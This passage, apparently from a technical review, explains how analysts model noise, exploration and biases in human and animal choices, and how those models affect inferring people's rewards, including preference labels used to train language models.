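| Curious and exact (bonus 10, β infinite) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Curious and less exact (bonus 8, β = 0.2) | 96% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Not curious (bonus 0, β = 0.125) | 73% | 27% | 0.125 |

The first player follows a plan without error, yet the fit suggests that points don't influence them. The second and third players get the same β because each takes the machine with the higher average 73% of the time. The second is in fact much more sensitive to points, but the fit treats their curiosity as error and so underestimates that sensitivity. If the analyst instead fixes β at 0.2 and lets the values vary, they will conclude that the second player likes something about the less familiar machine that is worth 8 points to them, but this preference would disappear in a game with only one choice to make.

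Fitting a model with an uncertainty bonus can still misclassify a strategy as noise if the bonus has the wrong form. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people drew cards to learn which of two decks on each of several tables held more of one colour. They were paid only for correct answers in a later test, so they had no reason to draw except to learn. They mostly chose the table they were less sure about, but when they knew very little about either table on offer, which happened on about a fifth of the draws, they chose the more familiar one. These choices were faster and did not impair learning, so people may have been saving effort. A model with a single fixed bonus would average the two tendencies and attribute the remaining variation to randomness.

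### Why noise might rise in longer games

Psychologists call the choices produced by an information bonus directed exploration, and they call the extra noise in long games random exploration, on the theory that people become more erratic on purpose. Choosing randomly is an easier way to explore than working out the ideal bonus, but it lowers scores in this task. The best strategy uses a bonus and no noise, and the students' bonuses were already larger than it requires.

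The rise in noise is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exploration than the rise in the bonus is. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, point out that the right first choice is much harder to work out when five more will follow, so people may make more errors. A wrong first choice also does less harm in a long game, because the player can use what they learn from it, so people may choose less carefully.

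*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used response times to test whether players choose more randomly in long games because they are hasty. It fitted a model in which a player accumulates evidence up to a threshold before choosing, and haste would lower that threshold. Most of the increase in randomness came instead from the payoffs having less influence relative to the noise. This could be deliberate, but a player who found the long game confusing might show the same pattern.

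The bonus and the noise seem to be separate. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, an area behind the forehead, affected directed but not random exploration.

### Errors made while learning

The Horizon equation places all the randomness at the moment of choice. Some of it may arise earlier, while people are working out what each option is worth. After each payoff, a learner revises their estimate of the option:

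new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate) + random error.

The random error is called learning noise. A person with learning noise may always pick the option with the highest estimate, but an analyst who calculates the estimates without the error will still see non-greedy choices, in which the chosen option does not have the highest calculated estimate.

Each estimate starts from the previous one, so an error carries over into later estimates. Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.3 ought to estimate machine A at 60 points and machine B at 50, but a random error puts B at 70. They play B, which pays 50, and their estimate falls to 64. They play B again, receive another 50, and lower their estimate to 59.8. They then go back to A. One error has produced two worse choices in a row. For a softmax chooser who takes B 10% of the time, each choice of B is independent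 of the last, so two in a row should happen only 1% of the time. This difference in timing allows a model to separate learning noise from choice noise.

An underestimate can last even longer than an overestimate. A player who wrongly estimates A's payoff at 40 abandons A. If they see only the payoffs of the machine they play, they get no evidence to correct the estimate, like the driver who never went near the 10-minute road.

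In 2019 a team of neuroscientists measured learning noise in 90 people who repeatedly chose between two options whose payoffs they had to learn. In one condition, people saw only the payoff of the option they chose, and in another they also saw what the other option would have paid. People had no reason to explore in the second condition, because they saw both payoffs whatever they chose.

Learning noise accounted for about 61% of non-greedy choices when people saw one payoff and about 86% when they saw both. Exploration could therefore account for at most about 39% of non-greedy choices in the first condition, and probably less, since learning noise left about 14% unexplained even when people saw both payoffs and had no reason to explore. These percentages are shares of non-greedy choices, so they do not show how many such choices people made in each condition.

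The team also replayed the same sequence of payoffs to see whether people would repeat their errors, as someone who always overreacts to a bad payoff would. About 68% of the noise was unpredictable because it did not repeat. Most of the rest looks like a consistent habit that the learning model had left out. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, and brief widening of the pupils both predicted the variability of the learning steps, which supports the idea that something varies during learning itself.

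Learning noise and temperature can also change independently. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* fits both and reports that in one of its three conditions, people chose more variably but learned more precisely, two changes that a single temperature would merge.

Learning noise could also account for much of the noise in short games of the Horizon task, because players have to average the payoffs they have seen. It is a less natural explanation for the increase in noise in long games, because players see the same number of payoffs before the first free choice in both. They would have to average the payoffs less precisely when they know that more choices are coming, which is possible because the horizon is visible from the start.

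### Lapses in rats

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) argue in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* that laboratory rats lapse because they are exploring, rather than because of inattention or clumsy movement, as researchers usually assume.

Their rats heard clicks, saw flashes or got both at once for one second. A rat could get water by going right if the rate was above 12.5 per second and left if it was below. The rats still made some errors at the most obvious rates. These lapses, added across high and low rates, came to 21% for clicks alone, 17% for flashes alone and 6% for both together.

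Inattention might explain this difference, because a signal that comes through two senses is harder to ignore. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues mixed in neutral trials, in which the click rate varied but the flashes always came at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that they were almost useless. These trials were just as noticeable as the ordinary combined ones, and a rat could not tell the two kinds apart without attending. If inattention caused the lapses, the rats should have lapsed equally often on both, but four of the five rats tested lapsed more on the neutral trials.

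The more telling experiments changed the reward for one answer. In the first, the water for a correct answer on the right rose from 24 to 36 microlitres. In the second, with other rats, it fell to 16. In the third, a wrong answer on the left earned water half the time when the rate was high. The explanations differ over which lapses should change:

- A rat that misses the signal has to guess, and it will favour the side that pays better. More water on the right should mean fewer lapses on high rates and more on low ones.
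- A rat that stumbles into the wrong port should do so as often as before.
- A rat that explores compares what the two answers are worth for the signal it has just perceived. More water on the right should reduce lapses on high rates only, because going right after a low rate still earns nothing.

In all three experiments, only the lapses on high rates changed. They fell when the right side gave more reward, and rose when it gave less or when wrong answers on the left were sometimes rewarded.

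The model that fitted best is itself a softmax. On an easy high-rate trial, going right is worth its reward r and going left is worth nothing, so the rat lapses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β × r)). Pisupati and colleagues let β fall when the rat is less certain what its actions are worth. If lapses start at 10% and β stays fixed, raising the reward by half cuts them to about 4%, and lowering it by a third raises them to about 19%.

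This evidence is strong against inattention at a fixed rate but weaker against rational inattention, the theory that attention responds to rewards. The table compares the two for a simplified task with only an easy high rate and an easy low rate. These are equally common, and lapses start at 10% on each. The attention figures come from the anchored softmax, with the same sensitivity to rewards.

| Change | Exploration: lapses on high and low rates | Rational inattention: lapses on high and low rates |
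|---|---|---|
| Right pays half as much again | 4% and 10% | 3% and 12% |
| Right pays a third less | 19% and 10% | 25% and 7% |
| Wrong answers on the left pay half the time on high rates | 25% and 10% | 42% and 5% |

The first two experiments used three rats each, so a change from 10% to 12% would be easy to miss. The third experiment is a better test, because rational inattention predicts that lapses on low rates will halve. Its five rats showed a change only on high rates, which favours exploration.

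On a few other trials, a light marked the port that held the water. Rats chose correctly on about 99% of these trials, whichever side had the larger reward. If the lapses came from clumsiness or a general preference for the side with the larger reward, rats would have made errors on these trials too. Temporarily silencing the secondary motor cortex or the posterior striatum on one side of the brain had much the same effect as lowering a reward. It increased lapses mainly on signals that called for a movement towards the opposite side, and it did not affect choices on the marked trials.

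It is harder to show that the rats lapsed in order to learn. Pisupati and colleagues did not vary how useful new information would be, as the Horizon task does. They found that the rats kept adjusting to results. After a reward on the right, lapses on high rates became rarer, and after a failure there they became more common. An animal that is still learning has some reason to explore, but it also has learning noise, which would produce similar results. A larger reward for the correct action widens the gap between its value and the other action's, so a random error in the estimates is less likely to reverse their order. The reward experiments show that the lapses depend on values, which both exploration and learning noise predict.

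### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson used repetition to find out how much of the noise in the Horizon task is random. They gave 65 students pairs of games with identical opening payoffs, several minutes apart, and did not tell them about the repeats. (They had excluded 15 others who did not clearly beat chance, but including them made little difference.)

Suppose a student takes the machine with the lower average in 30% of games of a certain kind. If each of those choices is an independent slip, the student's two choices in a repeated game will differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of cases. If the payoffs determine the choices, for example because the student dislikes any machine that has just paid badly, the two choices will never differ. The students' choices differed at a rate between these extremes in both short and long games.

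Wang and Wilson divided the noise in the Horizon equation into a part that stays the same when a game is repeated and a part drawn anew each time. The repeatable part made up about 14% of the variance (95% interval 5% to 29%), so up to 86% was random. But in simulations, the method recovered only 68% of the true standard deviation of the repeatable part. If the same bias affected the students' data, the repeatable share would be about 26%.

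The 86% is also an upper limit because it includes the effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where a student was looking, whether they were fidgeting, or what had happened in the previous game. Even a completely systematic response to any of these would count as random.

Both parts of the noise were larger in long games, and they grew in about the same proportion. Giving the payoffs less weight could produce both increases. If a student halves the weight on the payoffs, everything else in the equation doubles relative to them, including both the noise that repeats and the noise that doesn't. The fitted information bonus would double too, since it is measured in points. Some of the increase in the bonus could therefore come from the lower weight on payoffs, without any extra curiosity. However, this cannot explain a bonus that rises from zero, and the brain-stimulation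 result suggests that directed exploration can change on its own.

Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the pooled data from 169,376 games to test whether a more flexible model could predict the choices that the softmax treats as noise.

| Model | First free choices predicted in short games | In long games |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with an information bonus, fitted to each player | 80% | 74% |
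| Neural networks told who was playing (average) | 82% | 76% |

The networks captured patterns that the simpler model had missed, but they improved about as much on short games as on long ones, so long games remained 6 percentage points less predictable. Practice does not explain this gap, because it was already present in each player's first game. The gap also remained when the networks' input included information from earlier games, although this covered only the dictated plays and not the players' own choices.

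Despite their title, Luo and colleagues concede that the remaining difference does not prove the choices were random. A network can find patterns only in the data it is given, and nobody recorded the players' gaze, boredom or restlessness.

### How much of the variability is exploration

The 2019 team concluded that most variability in their task came from imprecise learning, not exploration. Wilson, Pisupati and their colleagues found signs of exploration in what others had dismissed as error. The results conflict less than these conclusions do, partly because the studies measure different things. The 2019 percentages are shares of all non-greedy choices. In the Horizon task, researchers infer exploration from the change in behavior between short and long games, without claiming that the noise in short games has any purpose.

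The neural networks mispredicted 18% of choices in short games, where exploring is useless, and 24% in long ones. Roughly, then, only a quarter of the unpredictability in long games was associated with the opportunity to use new information. In the 2019 experiments, exploration accounts for at most 39% of non-greedy choices. The tasks and measures are too different to average the two figures, but both suggest that exploration explains less than half of what a temperature would capture. Neither figure covers the rats, whose lapses may be mostly exploration, mostly learning noise or a mixture.

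The word "random" also causes confusion, because people can choose at random without exploring, and can explore without randomness by following an information bonus. Wang and Wilson's 86% is therefore compatible with a great deal of exploration or with none. The table shows how four sources of worse choices should respond to the changes made in these studies.

| Source | One choice left instead of six | Both payoffs shown | Same game again | Better option improved |
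|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bonus | Worse choices stop | Worse choices stop | Same answer | Fewer worse choices |
| Deliberate randomness | Fewer worse choices | Fewer worse choices | Answer may change | Fewer worse choices |
| Learning noise | No clear change | Worse choices continue | Answer may change | Fewer worse choices |
| Lapses at a fixed rate | No change | Worse choices continue | Answer may change | No change |

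Repeating a game isolates the information bonus but cannot separate fixed lapses, deliberate randomness and learning noise from one another. Changing the rewards, as with the rats, isolates fixed lapses. To separate deliberate randomness from learning noise, an experimenter has to change what the chooser can learn.

Without such an experiment, the amount of exploration an analyst finds depends heavily on how they define it. Chen, Knep and colleagues (2021), in *Sex differences in learning from exploration*, gave 32 mice a choice between two touchscreen targets whose chances of reward drifted over time. They used two methods to label choices as exploration. The first counted any choice that went against the values in a learning model. The second counted choices made during periods when the mouse switched quickly between targets, whatever the values were. The two sets of labels correlated at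 only 0.42. By the second method, males explored on 73% of trials and females on 55%, though females earned as many rewards as males. The second set of labels explained more of the variation in response times, which is some evidence in its favour.

*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning develops, describes the same difficulty in interpreting age differences in β that Bolenz and colleagues found.

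The horizon also affects how much a choice reveals about a person's values, which matters to any program that infers rewards from someone who is still learning. Suppose a visitor spends six nights in a city. She eats at a different restaurant on each of the first five nights and returns to the second restaurant on the sixth. Fitting a softmax to all six dinners would give only a slight preference for the second restaurant and a lot of noise. Her first five choices are weak evidence of which food she likes, since she had not tasted it yet. On the last night she had nothing to gain from further information, so her return is much better evidence of what she enjoyed, provided she remembers the meals correctly.

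## Reward learning from simulated people with known flaws

Researchers can't measure the error in an inference about a real person's values without already knowing those values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this problem by simulating people. They gave each simulated person a set of rewards and a flaw, had a program infer the rewards from the person's actions, and measured how much probability it assigned to the true rewards.

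### Eight flaws in one calculation

A perfect planner works out the value of a situation s from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the expected (reward + γ × V(next situation)),

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. Chan and colleagues produced each flaw by altering one part of this calculation.

| Flaw | Part altered | How the simulated person behaves |
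|---|---|---|
| Softmax noise | Taking the highest value | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Chances of each outcome | Is too sure, or not sure enough, of what an action will lead to |
| Optimism or pessimism | Chances of each outcome | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Rewards | Is less and less sensitive as gains and losses grow, and may weigh losses more heavily |
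| Extremal bias | Adding up rewards | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Heavy discounting | γ | Gives later rewards little weight |
| Short horizon | Number of steps considered | Ignores everything beyond a certain step |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Optimism and the illusion of control are false beliefs, and a short horizon is a limit on computation. None of the eight flaws involves inattention or deliberate exploration.

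The simulated people acted in three kinds of environment. The simplest were 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible combinations of reward values. The second was a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with two reward squares, worth 0 to 4 points each, and holes that subtracted 10 points. One move in five slid off to the side. In the third, a driver had to merge into a lane between two slower cars.

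### Flaws that reveal more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues first told the program which flaw the person had and how strong it was. Given 30 steps of behaviour in the random worlds, the program inferred rewards better from a flawed person than from a perfect planner for seven of the eight flaws (all but prospect bias), when each flaw was set to its best strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The researchers had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from.

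A perfect chooser's behaviour shows only which option is best. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the first option, so the analyst never learns how much it is worth. A softmax chooser with a β of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on whether it is worth 1, 2 or 3. Chan and colleagues prove that in cases like this, softmax choices reveal the value completely while perfect choices reveal nothing. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the exact choice probabilities, but in practice it would take dozens of choices to tell 88% from 95%, and the analyst must also know β.

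Short-sightedness can reveal what a person values even when they never act randomly. In one version of the ice grid, the larger reward is worth 4 and lies on the far side of a hole, while a smaller reward is closer. A perfect planner makes the detour to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. An analyst who knows about the five-step limit can therefore learn from one walk whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or 0.

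The driving results follow the same logic. Four simulated drivers differed only in how much they cared about maintaining speed, so a random guess at a driver's preference would be right a quarter of the time.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true preference (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

When the drivers planned seven steps ahead, all four merged between the other cars, and the program learned almost nothing. When they planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. The percentages would fit a split of two to two at three steps and one to three at five.

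If people with different rewards all do the same thing on this road, a program that only has to drive there can copy them without knowing their rewards. In a second test, the program estimated the rewards from the seven-step driver's behaviour and drove by that estimate. The estimate was poor, but the program still achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight on. Chan and colleagues point out that the rewards themselves matter when the program has to act somewhere new.

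An analyst can also get the missing information by changing the environment in which the expert acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration, based on which one should reveal the most about rewards that are still uncertain. In simulations, the program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments.

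### Treating every flaw as noise

Chan and colleagues then had the program assume softmax noise whatever the person's real flaw was. This worsened its inferences far more than switching from one correctly modelled flaw to another did. In some cases the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether. In the random worlds, for example, a program that observes no behaviour gives the true rewards a probability of 1 in 64, so one that does worse must have become confident of something false.

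In the ice grid, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead cannot see the larger reward at the top, so they walk to the smaller one at the bottom. Under the softmax, that walk would be very unlikely unless the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one. Suppose the program is comparing the true values, 4 at the top and 1 at the bottom, with the reverse. Ignoring slips and the length of the walk, one trip to the bottom multiplies the odds of the reverse by exp(3β). That factor is about 20 when β is 1 and about 10 trillion when β is 10, the value that Chan and colleagues assumed in the random worlds.

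An imperfect model was enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases the program did much better than the softmax when its model had the right flaw at the wrong strength. It also did better when it modeled a short horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse. But it gained more from a flawed person than from a perfect planner only when its model of the flaw was precise. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from data. It had very little benefit over the softmax, which Shah and colleagues blamed on the brittleness of their neural network.

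### A wrong β and a wrong kind of model

If the person really is a softmax chooser, assuming the wrong β is a much milder mistake, because the inferred rewards are still in the right order and only their scale is wrong.

In an appendix to their November 2026 paper, Villin and colleagues put a limit on the harm. Their program learns rewards from an expert and then acts as a softmax chooser itself, using the β it has assumed. The added loss is at most proportional to

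(true β / assumed β − 1)².

This factor is 0.01 if the true β is 10% higher than the assumed one and 0.04 if it is 20% higher, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the limit. More demonstrations do not remove the loss, because it arises from the program acting a little too consistently or too erratically for the rewards it is meant to serve. A program that always took the best plan would lose nothing, because getting the scale of the rewards wrong does not change which plan is best.

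The bound holds only for small mismatches, and only if the rescaled rewards stay within the range the analyst considers possible. It also covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal, but only if some nearby set of rewards would explain everything they do.

The table shows why the kind of model matters more than β. One person sees both rewards on the grid and takes the larger 19 times out of 20. The other sees only the smaller reward and takes it 19 times out of 20. In each case, an analyst infers that the reward the person usually takes is worth ln(19)/β more than the other.

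| Assumed β | Inferred from the person who sees both | Inferred from the short-sighted person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Larger reward is better by 29 | Smaller reward is better by 29 |
| 1 | Larger reward is better by 2.9 | Smaller reward is better by 2.9 |
| 10 | Larger reward is better by 0.29 | Smaller reward is better by 0.29 |

Changing β alters the size of the gap in both columns, but no positive β corrects the order in the last one.

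Hong and colleagues' guarantee limits the error in the inferred rewards when assumed behaviour is close to actual behaviour. It is little help with the short-sighted walker, because the softmax predicts that they will usually go to one reward and they nearly always go to the other. The guarantee is more useful when the analyst knows that the person is short-sighted but is slightly wrong about the horizon. Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model was good enough in that case.

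### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A wrong β does more harm when the analyst combines several kinds of evidence, because people may make more mistakes in some than in others. Suppose someone has a β of 10 when comparing two routes for a robot and a β of 0.1 when steering the robot themselves. An analyst who assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate a true reward gap of 1 as 10 from the comparisons and as 0.1 from the steering. Each set of estimated rewards is in the right order, but combining them would make a trivial preference from the comparisons look much stronger than an important one from the steering.

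Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. Simulated people taught a robot to move around a grid by demonstrating a route, by choosing between two routes, or by stopping the robot partway. For each kind of feedback, the researchers did the following:

1. They gave the person four known sets of rewards in turn, and collected five pieces of feedback on each.
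2. They found the β that made this feedback most probable.
3. They used that β to infer an unknown set of rewards from five more pieces of feedback.

When the simulated people chose by softmax, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. A default β of 1 did much worse for very erratic people, whose true β was below 1, but only slightly worse when the true β was above 1.

This seems to conflict with the claim that a wrong β only rescales the rewards, but that claim depends on having plenty of data and rewards that can take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues' program had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 possible sets of rewards, so it could not always account for a clumsy choice by shrinking every reward. When it couldn't, it had to treat the choice as evidence for different rewards.

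A small example shows why overestimating β is worse. Suppose a person with a β of 0.5 prefers A to B by 2, so they choose A 73% of the time. The analyst knows the size of the gap but not which option is better, and starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. The person has about a 12% chance of picking B at least three times in five choices.

| Assumed β | Odds after five choices of A | Odds after two choices of A and three of B |
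|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 for A | 1.1 to 1 for B |
| 0.5 (correct) | 148 to 1 for A | 2.7 to 1 for B |
| 5 | Over a billion trillion to 1 for A | 22,000 to 1 for B |

An analyst who assumes too low a β learns slowly but still favours the correct answer when the choices are good. If the assumed β is too high, one unlucky run is enough to overturn earlier evidence of 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the true rewards remain among the best explanations under any assumed β if the person never makes a mistake, but that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true rewards falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

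They also simulated people with three of Chan and colleagues' flaws, adding softmax noise with a β of 1. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations of people with heavy discounting or extremal bias, but inference was often still far worse than with the correct model of the flaw. Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best-fitting β for an optimist depended on which rewards they were pursuing, so a β fitted on the calibration tasks did not carry over to the next task. At the most extreme settings, no softmax model matched the optimist's behaviour under any rewards.

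When the simulated people discounted the future very heavily, a softmax model could reproduce their behaviour almost exactly, and the fitted β barely changed from one set of rewards to another. The rewards inferred with this model were still worse than those inferred with the correct one, because many different sets of rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

β also affects which question is worth asking. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of routes, so it can reveal a lot about a careful person. An erratic person will often produce a route that says little about what they want. A comparison offers only two routes, and the program can choose a pair that will be informative. In the simulations, demonstrations revealed more at high values of β and comparisons revealed more at low ones, even when β was the same for both.

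Seven people then tried the same kind of task. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned sets of rewards. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations, made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, and helped most when the program could choose which to ask for. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The researchers had also made the demonstrations hard on purpose, with slippery controls. The lower β for demonstrations was therefore partly a measurement of the controls, and the same people would presumably have had a higher β with better ones. (Some developers of language models go further and adjust β for each comparison.)

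### Mistakes that people repeat

Even with a separate β for each kind of feedback, a softmax model treats a person's choices as independent once the rewards are known. Under the model, taking a wrong turning yesterday does not make someone more likely to take it again today. Recent methods still rely on this assumption. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards and the uncertainty about them from behaviour in settings as complex as Atari games. It uses a single β and treats choices as independent given the values of the actions. In 100 small simulated worlds, its 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time. However, the simulated experts chose by softmax, so the test did not measure how far off the ranges would be for someone who keeps repeating a mistake.

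Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the softmax to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward from following the policy).

A person is likely to have a good policy, but may have a somewhat worse one and follow it consistently. Each action the analyst sees is then evidence about which policy the person has.

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Suppose there are only two policies, mostly A and mostly B, and that people follow their usual route on 95% of days. Because B is better, the analyst begins with odds of 9 to 1 for mostly B, which gives a 14% chance of seeing route A on the first day. A softmax over single trips would keep predicting 14%. If the analyst models policies instead, each trip by route A multiplies the odds of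 mostly A by 19, so after four days the analyst is almost certain that the person's policy is mostly A and predicts route A with a probability of 95%.

A realistic task has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current situation and a string of random numbers, and returns the probability of each action. Each string produces a different policy. The training rewarded the network for producing policies that did well at the task and differed from one another. Laidlaw and Dragan then trained a second network on thousands of games played by these artificial policies to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier ones. This process required no data from people, but it did require knowing the goal of the task.

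They tested the predictions on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In all three kitchens, the ordinary softmax predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, and it adapted to each new player within a game of under three minutes. Players who took an inefficient step in a certain position tended to repeat it when the position recurred, and the policy model learned to predict this.

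Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a person. When tested with a simulated player that imitated people, the partners trained on the policy model scored higher in all three kitchens. Surprisingly, giving those partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come from training with a wide variety of players rather than from adapting to one player's habits, although Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may just be harder to train.

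They did not test reward inference, because everyone playing Overcooked has the same known goal. They argue that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the rewards are known, it cannot recover the right rewards from behaviour alone. This claim is probably too strong, because in Kim and colleagues' road-crossing task, the standard method predicted actions much less accurately than the new one, yet the two methods inferred fairly similar rewards.

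Modeling people as choosing policies could still correct one specific error. When the driver wrongly believed that the 10-minute road was closed, the softmax analyst multiplied the odds that he liked the slow road by 7.4 after every trip. If the analyst instead assumed that the driver had chosen a fixed habit once, the factor of 7.4 would apply only once. After ten trips, the odds that he liked the fast road would have fallen from 1,000:1 to 135:1, and further trips would not change them. The analyst would still have moved in the wrong direction, but would no longer become more confident with each trip. The analyst would also still not know whether the habit came from a false belief, too little planning or a real liking for the road.

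### People who are still learning

The policy model also assumes that a habit stays the same, but a new player or a newcomer to a city may be improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) proves what an analyst can infer under two assumptions about how a person learns.

One assumption is that the person has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An analyst who only wants to act well for such a person can copy their latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the analyst's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

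The analyst cannot learn much else. Suppose someone eats at the same restaurant every night. They have no regret whether they love it and dislike the others or like all the restaurants equally. Both explanations predict the same dinners forever, so no method is guaranteed to recover how much they like each restaurant. If that restaurant closes, the analyst has no basis for recommending another.

The other assumption is that the person chooses by softmax on estimates that approach the true rewards. The analyst can then infer the rewards from how often the person takes each option. Early choices, which are based on poor estimates, matter less as more choices are recorded. If the person's estimates improve quickly enough, the upper bound on the error per prediction shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices.

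This guarantee requires the analyst to know β and the person to have tried every option. It is also weak when some options are rarely chosen, because the error bound contains a factor of one over the frequency of the rarest option. The bound is 25 times as loose when that option is chosen 1% of the time as when it is chosen 25% of the time. The good results therefore depend on the learner still making some worse choices, for the same reason that a perfect planner revealed so little in Chan and colleagues' simulations. The paper concedes that a perfect softmax chooser would need exact estimates of every option's value, which is hardly realistic for people.

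### The limits of simulated people

These proofs and simulations show what an analyst would conclude if people had a particular flaw, but not how many people have it or how strong it is. Chan and colleagues note that real people have a mixture of irrationalities, some still undiscovered. Their simulated people had one flaw at a time, and the program that learned so much from them was given the flaw's exact strength. With a real person, the analyst has to estimate the flaw as well as the reward, often from the same choices, as Jacob and colleagues did with their inference budgets.

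Researchers who build a simulation also define which behaviour counts as a flaw. Chan and colleagues decided that their simulated people valued the total reward, so caring mainly about the best moment was an error. But a real person who plans a holiday around one spectacular day may want exactly that. Similarly, a person who heavily discounts future rewards may be impatient in a way they would defend on reflection. Every simulated person also has definite rewards to recover, unlike the job seeker who could not weigh family against money.

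The tests with real people avoided these difficulties by assigning the goal, so researchers could check their results against it. Ghosal and colleagues told their seven participants which squares to value, and the Overcooked players all had to deliver soup. But people may be more or less careful about a goal a researcher gives them than about one of their own.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more. The analyst would then know roughly which flaw to expect. They did not test this, and a person asked to plan only three steps ahead might well look further.

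## Preference labels used to train language models

Developers of language models collect preference labels to find out what people want, so they cannot assign people a goal and check their inferences against it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust this reward model to make the labels as probable as possible. They calculate the probability of each label with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the value gap is the difference in reward between the two answers, and set β to 1 for every annotator and every comparison. Dong and colleagues allow each annotator to have their own utilities, but in their account developers still pool the labels and fit one reward to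 everybody. The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### What a 60% majority can mean

Suppose half the annotators read carefully and choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, while the other half click at random. Together they choose A 60% of the time, which gives a fitted reward gap between the answers of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The careful readers alone would give ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

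Random clicking shrinks large gaps more than small ones. If half the annotators click at random and the careful readers pick A 99% of the time, the careful readers' labels alone give a gap of 4.6, but A's share of the pooled labels is 74.5% and the fitted gap is 1.07. The fitted gap cannot exceed ln(3), or 1.10, however much better A is. No single β can correct both gaps, because it would have to be 0.48 for the weak preference and 0.23 for the strong one. A model with a lapse rate of 50% would recover both.

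Other groups can produce a 60% majority. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when annotators must pick one of two answers, anonymous labels are not enough to distinguish random variation, lasting disagreement and hidden ties. Developers can separate the three by asking the same annotator twice and offering a "no preference" button. The table applies both tests to four invented groups.

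| Group | Picks A | Changes answer when asked again | Presses "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Half pick A 70% of the time, half click at random | 60% | 46% | 17%, if the clickers use all three buttons equally |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 40% | 80% |

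The fitted gap is 0.41 for all four groups, which corresponds to a faint preference for A. Nobody has that preference in the group where 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Treating this group's disagreement as noise would lead a developer to give everyone A, which is always the wrong answer for 40% of them. A developer who knew about the split could instead ask users which kind of answer they want.

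In the repeat test, an annotator who guessed the first time may remember the guess and repeat it, which would look like a lasting opinion. It would also take thousands of repeats to distinguish the second group's 46% from the first group's 48%. Following each annotator over many questions works better, since random clickers agree with other people only by chance.

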